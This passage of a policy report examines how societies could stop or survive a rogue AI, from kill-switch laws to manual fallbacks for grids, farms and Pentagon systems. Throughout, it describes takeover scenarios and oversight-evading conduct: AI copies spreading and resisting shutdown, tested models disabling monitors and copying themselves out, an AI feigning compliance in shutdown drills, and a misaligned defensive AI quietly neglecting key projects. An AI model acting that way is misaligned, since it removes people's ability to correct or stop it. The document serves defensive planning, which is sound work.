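Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, although it is still highly speculative. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would spread to the computers the rogue AI was using and keep them busy with useless calculations. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find and delete copies of the rogue AI.

Both the hunters and the digital vermin would have to get into computers that the rogue AI controlled and might have secured against them. People would also need to keep the hunters under control, which Vermeer suspects may be incompatible with making them effective. A hunter held to strict limits might lose to an opponent that had none, while one with enough freedom to win might become a second rogue AI. People could build an off switch into the digital vermin to get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and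 use it first.

AIs hunting a rogue AI would have a large advantage in computing power. People could give them whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to run on whatever computers it could break into. This would help most in the early days, before the rogue AI had earned money or recruited people to rent chips for it.

Vermeer suggests combining the options, starting with AI hunters, restricting the internet to limit the rogue AI's spread, and using electromagnetic pulses only as a last resort. The formula for the number of copies shows why a combination could work. If each copy makes one new copy a day and hunters then delete 40 per cent of the total, the number still grows by 20 per cent a day. If a partial internet shutdown reduced the new copies each copy makes from 1 to 0.1 a day, the same hunters would cut 10,000 copies to about one in a little over three weeks.

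However, the hunters would travel over the same internet as the copies. If the shutdown also reduced the share of copies they deleted each day from 40 to 5 per cent, the number of copies would still rise by about 4.5 per cent a day. A shutdown would help only if it slowed the rogue AI much more than it slowed the hunters, for instance if people had already installed hunters in the main data centres.

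### How far do Vermeer's doubts reach?

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not stop an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important. This conclusion follows partly from his assumptions that the rogue AI can survive without human maintainers, which no AI can do today, and that the United States acts alone, with no time to arrange help.

He therefore recommends that governments plan together before a crisis, so that each could act quickly in its own territory. A government can give local power companies and data centres orders that no foreign country could enforce from a distance. If a rogue AI's copies still depended on people for electricity and spare parts, many local shutdowns at once could leave the copies with few large computers to run on.

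Such a plan would have gaps. A government might refuse to take part because it doubted the threat or hoped to use the AI itself. The plan would fail against a superior AI with its own industry, because nobody could reach its power plants to turn them off.

### What would officials do in the first week?

RAND has also rehearsed this kind of crisis in a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. The 50 participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

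In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

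The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What participants wanted to do | How they would treat China |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | Respond to an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | As an enemy |
| **Terrorists** | Build a broad international coalition | As a useful partner |
| **A rogue AI** | Lock down networks before it spread further | As a partner they needed at once |

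The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China to help lock down networks. If the government wrongly blamed China for the attacks in the first week, it could therefore lose the cooperation it needed in the second. A rogue AI that understood this would have a reason to make its attacks look like China's work. Identifying the attacker may also take longer than a week, given that OpenAI took nine days to identify agents from its own test.

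Participants looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles.

The participants also wanted to switch off only the most dangerous machines, but found they didn't know how. The government would need to know which machines were in use, which were vulnerable and which companies could shut them down. Many of the robots might have come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to help too. Some participants wanted switches built physically into the machines, in case a compromised machine ignored an order sent over the network.

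Smith and colleagues list other things that participants wished somebody had prepared:

- Experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, probably borrowed from AI companies, since that is where most of them work.
- Communications that the AI had not compromised.
- Backup systems for finance, food and health care.
- A private channel to the Chinese government, set up before any crisis.
- Ways to deter other countries from taking advantage of the confusion.
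- A plan for telling the public what to do.

Participants disagreed about the last of these. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Participants in every run also wanted to counterattack the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer judged very unpromising in his paper a month after the report came out.

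The exercises can't show whether a shutdown would work, because their designers decided what the AI did and how far it had spread. The exercises are better evidence about preparation. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far, and they said the United States had not done the thinking a shutdown plan would require.

### Should the law require an off switch?

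The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. The Hugging Face attack drew attention to the bill but didn't inspire it. The draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

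The draft would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and that earn a company at least $500 million a year. The company would have to be able to stop the system, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to do so after a serious incident. Such incidents include an AI sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or causing at least ten deaths through conduct that nobody intended.

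Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and that government officials would have no direct access to its servers. Officials could begin with a milder measure than a shutdown, such as reducing the AI's computing power. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

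A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, which may be too little. A company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would lose about $55 million in revenue for each day the model was off, so paying the fine would be cheaper. The government could also take the company to court, but that might take too long in an emergency.

After a shutdown, the company would have to keep the model's parameters and records. Investigators could then study a copy for weaknesses, as researchers did with KataGo, and use what they learned against copies elsewhere.

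The draft doesn't count incidents that occur during structured testing, which is a significant gap. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a test, so a company could argue that the law didn't apply, and the government could reply that breaking into another company's systems was no longer part of the test. The draft also covers only systems that companies make available to others, so it may not cover models they use only internally. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's 15 days might not have begun until 20 July.

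According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November 2026. It would include emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

### California's plan

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order did not require companies to do anything.

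Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would let the state order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut them down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI. All of this needs new legislation, and state legislators return on 7 December.

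### The case for and against

Supporters of a bill to require a kill switch for AI say that no law currently guarantees that an AI company can shut down its own models, and they want the federal government to have clear authority to order a shutdown. According to the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. These tests show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

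Some supporters think a required switch would also help the companies. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares it to the brakes that let a car go fast. He expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers for riskier work. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to build the switch even without a law, though a law would still let outsiders check that it worked.

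Several of the largest AI developers fiercely opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that a sudden shutdown under the federal bill would also hit businesses that had done nothing wrong. Another objection is that officials could use the power too readily or for political ends. A hacker or a hostile government could also target a switch that stops an important AI and use it to cut off everyone who relies on that AI. Participants in two of the RAND exercises raised similar worries about security and civil rights when they discussed putting switches in many products.

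Bureau of AI, a trade website, objects that the proposals use terms such as "serious and immediate danger" without specifying what evidence would meet them, so officials would have to decide under pressure. It recommends that companies write down in advance which events would trigger a shutdown and who could order it, then practise the shutdown and record how long it takes and what else stops working.

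Practice shutdowns would also address some of the other objections. Customers would find out what they lose when the AI is turned off, and officials would be less likely to hesitate or overreact if they had seen a shutdown before. But an AI that wanted to avoid shutdown might comply with drills and resist only a real shutdown.

None of these laws would do much about copies that had already escaped, so a required switch would be most useful in the first hours or days, when stopping the original could still keep it from spreading.

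If an AI was embedded in the economy, the hard part of a shutdown would be replacing its work. Under the federal draft, regulators would consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. An earlier version might be the quickest way to restore those services, but it could have the same hidden goals as the version that was shut down.

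## Could essential services run without AI?

People who shut down an AI will still need water, electricity, food and ambulances the next day. If the AI helped provide these, people will need a fallback that works without it.

A working fallback for a service run by AI generally consists of manual controls, spare parts, trained staff, offline records and regular drills. Suppose an AI runs an ambulance control room, where it answers calls, locates each caller and sends the nearest crew. To take over, human dispatchers need radios they can work themselves, batteries for the radios, and a printed street index in case the computers are down too. There have to be enough dispatchers for the busiest hour of the week, and they have to have practised.

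Running a service without AI takes working controls, parts, staff and records, and if one of these is missing, the others may be useless. Ten dispatchers with working radios can't send an ambulance to an address they can't find, and two dispatchers with a printed index can't keep up with 40 callers. Suppose each of the four has a 90 per cent chance of being in order, independently of the others. The chance that all four are in order is then only 66 per cent. Drills show people what is missing while they still have time to fix it. If drills raise each chance to 98 per cent, the chance that all four are in order rises to 92 per cent.

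The shipping company Maersk nearly lost its records in 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread through its network. According to Andy Greenberg in *Wired* (2018), Maersk had about 150 servers that copied the same essential data to one another, so any of them could replace the rest. The malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

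On 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw cursors move on their screens and open circuit breakers at their substations. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how attackers did this to three companies at almost the same time, opening breakers at more than 50 substations and cutting off about 225,000 customers.

The companies took their control systems offline, sent engineers to work the substations by hand, and restored power in six hours. But the attackers had also overwritten the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies were still operating the breakers manually more than two months later.

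The attackers had also prepared to hinder repairs. They had scheduled backup power supplies for telephones and data centres to switch off. They wiped computers and flooded one company's call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report outages. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American power industry's information-sharing centre and a cybersecurity training company, compares these steps to burning bridges, but they didn't stop engineers from driving to substations.

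The engineers had the fairly simple job of reconnecting customers. The power stations and main transmission lines were still working, so they didn't have to balance supply and demand across a whole country. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. A country whose AI balances the grid through two million batteries and car chargers would have no equivalent to closing a breaker by hand.

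Manual operation also takes far more people. Keeping one person at a substation day and night requires about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works perhaps 35 of them. At that rate, 50 substations need 250 people and 1,000 need 5,000. Crews who drive between sites can cover more substations, but they take longer to respond.

### Making aluminium without computers

On 19 March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro lost most of its computer systems to ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays. The BBC reported that the attack hit 22,000 computers at 170 sites and that the company's 35,000 employees went back to pen and paper.

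Most of the company coped well. Four of its five business areas were producing at normal capacity eight days later, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* (2019), although with manual workarounds. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, shapes aluminium into components for carmakers, builders and others. Insurance Journal (2019), AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity* and Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) reported its output at different stages, and so did the company:

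| Date in 2019 | Output compared with normal | Part of Extruded Solutions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **21 March** | 50% | All | Insurance Journal |
| **25 March** | 60% | All | AlCircle |
| **28 March** | 80–85% | Three of its four units | Hydro |
| **5 April** | About 90% | Three of its four units | Norsk Hydro |
| **Late April** | About 85% | All | Process Engineering |

The fourth unit, Building Systems, was still almost at a standstill after a week. A likely reason for the difference is that a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while staff making building parts need to know exactly what each customer ordered, even if they know how to run the machines.

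Hydro acknowledges that its manual procedures took a lot of work. The BBC reported that long-retired employees came back to help run machines the old way, but many production lines had to stop. The company estimated the cost of the first full week at 300 to 350 million kroner, or about $40 million. Hydro could call on outside experts, and its customers could buy aluminium from competitors in the meantime. If every producer had lost the same systems that week, neither would have helped much.

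### Old methods that governments have kept or revived

The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in 2006, when satellite navigation seemed to have made this unnecessary. It began teaching ships' navigators again in 2011, and the Naval Academy followed in 2015, according to the *Capital Gazette*, a newspaper in Annapolis. The Academy's lessons took three hours. A navigator with a sextant can fix a ship's position to within about a mile and a half, while a satellite receiver is accurate to a few metres. A sextant is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a harbour in fog, which also hides the stars.

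The Navy could revive celestial navigation cheaply, because sextants last for decades and printed almanacs still give the positions of the stars. Merchant officers had kept learning it, so there were people who could teach it. Three hours of lessons won't make anyone an expert, but officers who know the principle can improve with practice.

Backups for power grids are harder to build. In December 2019 Congress passed a law authorising $10 million for national laboratories to study how utilities could protect their most important controls, including by replacing some digital equipment with simpler devices that people operate by hand. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch, who wrote the law, pointed to Ukraine, where manual equipment had limited the damage from a cyberattack. The work led to a national strategy in 2022, which encourages engineers to design systems so that a hacked computer can't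 cause a disaster but doesn't require utilities to install manual controls.

Satellite navigation also supplies the precise time that phone networks, banks and power grids use to synchronize their equipment. The consultancy London Economics estimated in 2023 that losing satellite navigation for a week would cost the United Kingdom about £7.6 billion. The best-known backup is eLoran, which uses radio stations on the ground. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of pulses from several stations. These pulses are much stronger than signals from space, so they are harder to jam.

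The US Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, an earlier version of the eLoran radio navigation system, in 2010. A law passed in December 2018 required the Department of Transportation to set up a ground-based backup for satellite timing within two years if Congress provided the money, but the deadline passed with no backup in place. In November 2025 the British government committed £71 million to developing eLoran, about 1 per cent of the estimated cost of a week without satellite navigation. A country that builds eLoran will still need to fit receivers in ships, phone masts and substations.

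### When customers suddenly lost two AI models

In June 2026 many organisations lost an AI system overnight. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the order didn't require a general shutdown. But Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones, so it cut off everybody, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which could have excluded some of the people who knew the models best.

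Little public evidence shows what customers used instead. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's newest models, so many customers could probably return to whatever they had used before. Going back would be much harder for customers who had spent ten years building everything around one model.

According to a legal article on Mondaq, keeping the model in a British data centre wouldn't have protected British companies, because the supplier can still disconnect it from abroad. Anthropic's standard contract also lets the company suspend a service that has become illegal, without compensating customers for their losses. The article recommends testing in advance whether staff could switch to another AI supplier, traditional technology or manual work. In its example, an accountancy firm that uses AI to register new clients might manage without it for a few days, but not for weeks or months.

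### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon had much longer to prepare for losing its AI model. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that in response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk on 27 February and allowed six months for another provider to take over. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces kept using Claude in the war.

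Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that engineers can install a different model on a classified network in minutes. Replacing Claude was harder because Pentagon staff had built automated procedures around it, and any replacement needed security approval. Staff had also learned which of Claude's answers to double-check, and a new model would make different mistakes. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving the work on Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

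In a Reuters report on the phase-out, published in Air Force Times, a contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Reuters also reported that some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Others put off the change, partly because they were still using Claude to build new procedures, and one federal agency planned to delay it, hoping the dispute would end.

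Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that it had moved about 90 per cent of the work by 10 September. He also said that Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than a month after his deadline.

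Michael's account conflicts with what other people told the BBC. In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline, several people familiar with the matter said that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to make the change look easy. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, who may not have known about every system.

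Conflicting court rulings made planning harder. A California judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that government contractors who rely on Anthropic's models still face disruption. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

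The Pentagon mostly replaced Claude with other AI. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Using several makes it easier to drop one, but it doesn't preserve anyone's ability to work without AI. One official told Vincent that they don't allow their team to bring them any work that hasn't gone through an AI at least once.

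Another official said that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government computers, where the AI tools were more limited. If that were typical, a team that lost the better tools would need 12 times as many people to do the same work in the same time. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a fallback can quickly become too slow to be a substitute.

Claude kept working throughout the 220 days, so staff could move one task at a time and compare the old system with the new one. An AI in conflict with its users might not let them do this.

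### A week or several years?

A fallback that is good enough for a week may fail over a year. Suppose that during an AI outage a hospital can do only half its usual routine surgery and has to postpone the rest. A week's outage leaves a backlog of three and a half days' work. If the hospital can afterwards do 10 per cent more than usual, it clears the backlog in 35 days. After a year's outage, clearing the backlog at that rate would take five years, and the hospital would have to decide which operations not to do at all.

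People can also put up with conditions for a week that they couldn't sustain for years. At Norsk Hydro, staff worked around the clock and pensioners came back to help. A fallback that has to last several years needs new recruits, factories that make spare parts, and someone willing to pay the wages. It also has to be good enough to serve as the ordinary service, because that is in effect what it becomes.

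In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become common. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a fault in one part quickly affects the others and people have little time to react. Adding AI agents to such systems would make events unfold even faster. Jackson argues that countries that recover well from AI incidents could overtake those that adopted AI first. Frequent small failures would also give staff some of the practice that Bainbridge said operators of very reliable machines lack.

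### When the opponent attacks the fallback

Unlike an accident, an attacker can adapt to the repairs. E-ISAC and SANS warn that the next attackers may deliberately do something different from what defenders have practised. The attackers in Ukraine may have spent six months or more studying the companies' networks. An AI that ran a service wouldn't have to break in, and it could read the emergency plan if staff had written it on a computer the AI could reach.

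| | Accident | Opponent that attacks the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **A week** | Overtime, paper records and help from firms that still have their systems | Separate communications, hidden plans, and spare parts stored near each site |
| **Years** | New recruits, a supply of parts and a choice of which services to shrink | The same, while replacing whatever the opponent destroys |

Defenders can make each site less dependent on the others. E-ISAC and SANS suggest running a damaged grid as separate islands that engineers can restore one at a time, and keeping backup means of communication ready. A town with its own small power station, a radio and a crew who know the local equipment could then operate without orders from the capital. But a small grid has less spare capacity if a generator fails, and many towns have no power station.

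Drills should include an opponent too, because staff who have practised only for storms might trust a message forged by an attacker. In November 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an exercise on Plum Island, off New York, in which engineers had to restart a blacked-out grid while another team attacked their systems.

If copies of a rogue AI spread across many networks, they would be most dangerous to a fallback that still used those networks. They could cancel orders for parts or send crews to the wrong place. They could not reach hand-operated valves or printed records without robots or human helpers.

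### Could people eat without electricity or industry?

In the worst case, people would lose the electricity grid along with the AI, either because they could not run the grid without the AI or because the AI had attacked it. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research charity, studies how people could survive a global loss of industry.

Modern farms depend on fuel, fertiliser and pesticides from factories. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would change if those factories stopped. Depending on the crop, yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, and would be 35 to 48 per cent below today's level once the stocks ran out. Losses could reach 75 per cent in parts of Europe, the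 Americas and Asia. Most African countries would lose less because they use fewer of these supplies.

Half the world need not starve if harvests fall, because people could eat crops that now go to animals and industry. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people eat only about 55 per cent of the world's crop calories directly. Another 36 per cent goes to animals, which return about an eighth of it as meat, milk and eggs, and the remaining 9 per cent goes to fuel and other industrial uses. People therefore get about 59 per cent of the calories today. If harvests fell by 40 per cent and people ate everything that was left, they would get 60 per cent of today's total.

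The difficulty would be getting food to where people need it. Cities rely on lorries and refrigerators for food and on electric pumps for water, so they would run short long before the first poor harvest. Countries that normally export grain might keep it. ALLFED's proposals include spreading instructions by shortwave radio, using wood ash as fertiliser, planting more land, and using animals to pull ploughs and carts.

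Some of these changes, such as going back to draft animals, would take years. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920. The whole country now has fewer than 7 million horses, and most have never pulled a plough. A mare usually has one foal a year, and the foal can't do heavy work until it is about three. Harnesses, ploughs and people who know how to use them are also scarce. Moersdorf and colleagues' estimates come from a model, since no industrial country has ever lost its factories and electricity for years at a time.

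ALLFED's plans would give people a chance of surviving the loss of an AI embedded in the economy, even if everything else in this section failed. Farms would be harder for an AI with its own industry to disable than a power grid, because they are spread over whole continents and can work without a network. But farmers with ploughs and horses couldn't defend their fields if the AI tried to take them.

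## Could humans defend themselves with AI that they control?

Farmers couldn't hold their fields against a powerful AI by themselves, but other AIs might not side with it and might help the farmers. If people still controlled an AI nearly as capable as their opponent, it could help them outthink that opponent.

### Copying the opponent's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explains why a majority might be safe even from a very clever minority. The name comes from game theory. If the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. An extra move never hurts in this game, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

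Christiano assumes that whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. Their influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 20 per cent of the world's resources, and people control the other 80 per cent with the help of AI that is just as capable. People could divide into four groups, each as strong as the misaligned AI, and each group could copy its strategy, for example by building chip factories if it does. All five parties would then be in the same position, so each could expect to end up with a fifth of everything, and people would keep their 80 per cent. They could do better by joining forces against the AI.

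### Why copying may fail

Christiano lists several ways the assumption could be false. The most basic is that people may not know how to make a capable AI trustworthy, or may be able to do so only with a lot of extra testing and a large loss of performance.

Making their AI safe would set people back only slightly if it used up resources just once. If it took a tenth of their resources, their share would fall from 80 to 78 per cent. Safety checks that slowed their growth would do more harm. If the misaligned AI doubled its resources every year while people's resources grew by only 80 per cent because of the checks, people would lose their fourfold lead in about 13 years. In a slower economy, where the AI's resources grew by 10 per cent a year and people's by 8 per cent, the lead would last about 75 years.

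Copying also has to be quick. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate rises, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. In his worst case, he said, somebody makes a sudden leap, such as developing nanotechnology, and takes over before anybody else can copy it.

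Humans are also vulnerable because they have bodies. An AI could threaten to release a virus that kills people and leaves computers unharmed. People could threaten to cut off the AI's electricity in return, but they need the same power stations.

People also spend much of what they have on living well now, while an AI might invest everything. Christiano thinks this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic argument. Wei Dai, who debated the post with him, replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

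Wei Dai's main objection is that an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, and one common mistake is failing to understand a subtle plan. Christiano answered that users wouldn't have to choose the plan, because they could ask for something like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control". Wei Dai suspected him of assuming narrow instructions when he argued that the AI was safe and broad ones when he argued that it could compete. In practice, defenders would have to choose between narrow and broad instructions, because an AI that waits for people to understand each step will be slower than one that doesn't.

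### Buterin's plan to favour defence

People might not have to match an opponent's every move if the world were harder to attack. In "My techno-optimism", Buterin proposes that people develop protective technologies faster than technologies that help attackers, which he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to achieve by itself. He calls this approach d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive" or "decentralised", among other things. Nielsen (2023) says it combines ideas that people often think are in tension.

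Buterin applied the plan to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everybody with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

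He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, instant tests threefold, and a stronger immune response by half as much again. Together that is a factor of

$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$$

Without immunity or precautions, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to at most one, so the disease would stop spreading. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined effect, and with a 10-fold reduction measles would still spread. If a new pathogen spread as easily as measles and the tests failed to recognise it, the reduction would be only sixfold, and each case would lead to two or three more.

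Even successful defences wouldn't protect the people the AI infected directly. If every three cases led to two more on average, a million direct infections would grow to a total of about three million before the spread stopped. To infect most people, the AI would therefore have to release its pathogen almost everywhere, which would give sensors more chances to detect it.

In computer security, Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, because developers could use AI to find and fix every serious flaw before releasing a program. He bases this partly on a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but his figures come from an AI-written survey and are weak evidence. He accepts that ordinary apps will stay buggy but thinks people can better secure the few systems that keep them alive.

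To protect people from persuasion, he wants each person to have a loyal AI on their own device that checks what they read. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumours. Protecting everyone this way might take too long, so he would start with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

Buterin says these defences would fail if Consensus-1 ran every country's police and armed forces, could hack all their defences at once, or controlled what people heard so completely that nobody tried to resist. He also admits that air filters won't stop tiny killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise). He expects people to deter a powerful AI by making an attack likely enough to partly fail, but he doesn't expect them to win such a war cleanly.

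Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers linked to Los Alamos, are less confident about deterrence. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they write that a rogue AI would have different motives from a human enemy and might be impossible to deter. They also doubt that armed forces can adapt fast enough, since even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

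### Replies from the authors of *AI 2027* and from Yudkowsky and Soares

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could stop any particular attack, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario. His main objection is that nobody would be left to prepare the defences. In the scenario, the leading companies' AIs are all misaligned, and he imagines those companies buying or crushing their rivals, so the second-strongest AI would also be against humans.

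He also thinks people need more than defensive protection. Even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. He points out that societies rely on police to catch murderers because giving everybody body armour wouldn't be practical.

The AI that people ask to develop their defences might itself be misaligned. Kokotajlo expects such an AI to make a show of funding many good projects while neglecting the few that could stop it. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, suggests asking human experts for their own list of the 50 best projects and seeing what the AI has left out. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's staff would agree on which omissions were suspicious. Experts already disagree about what AI companies ought to be doing, and most people don't treat the companies' choices as proof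 of bad intent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the discussion without having read Buterin's essay, but he challenged the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before such cases appeared. This is a fair point about how slowly people prepare, but it doesn't show that the defences would fail if somebody built them.

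Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares implies a more fundamental objection. If people can't predict what a trained AI will want, a superintelligence built for defence could become a second opponent. Vermeer had the same worry about AI hunters.

### When does more effort help the defender?

Attackers will have AI too, so it matters whether attackers or defenders gain more as both sides' AI improves. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts predictions that new technology will upset the balance between attack and defence, citing the lack of a clear long-run trend in deaths from conflict. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths don't measure how easy it is to attack. Nuclear missiles, for example, have killed nobody in war, but no country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack.

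Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that the answer can depend on how much effort both sides are already making. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. If both search at random and neither finds more than N, the attacker can expect to be left with

$$A \times \left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

flaws that still work. For a program with 100 flaws and two equally good searchers, this gives:

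| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, better searching helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the defender has found more than half of them, further improvement helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions. A thin line of troops leaves gaps where an attacker can concentrate its forces, but with enough troops the defender can cover the whole front. They think it plausible that France would have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost was one reason France didn't extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border.

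The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover everything an attacker could strike. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is unlikely against missiles but possible against drone swarms.

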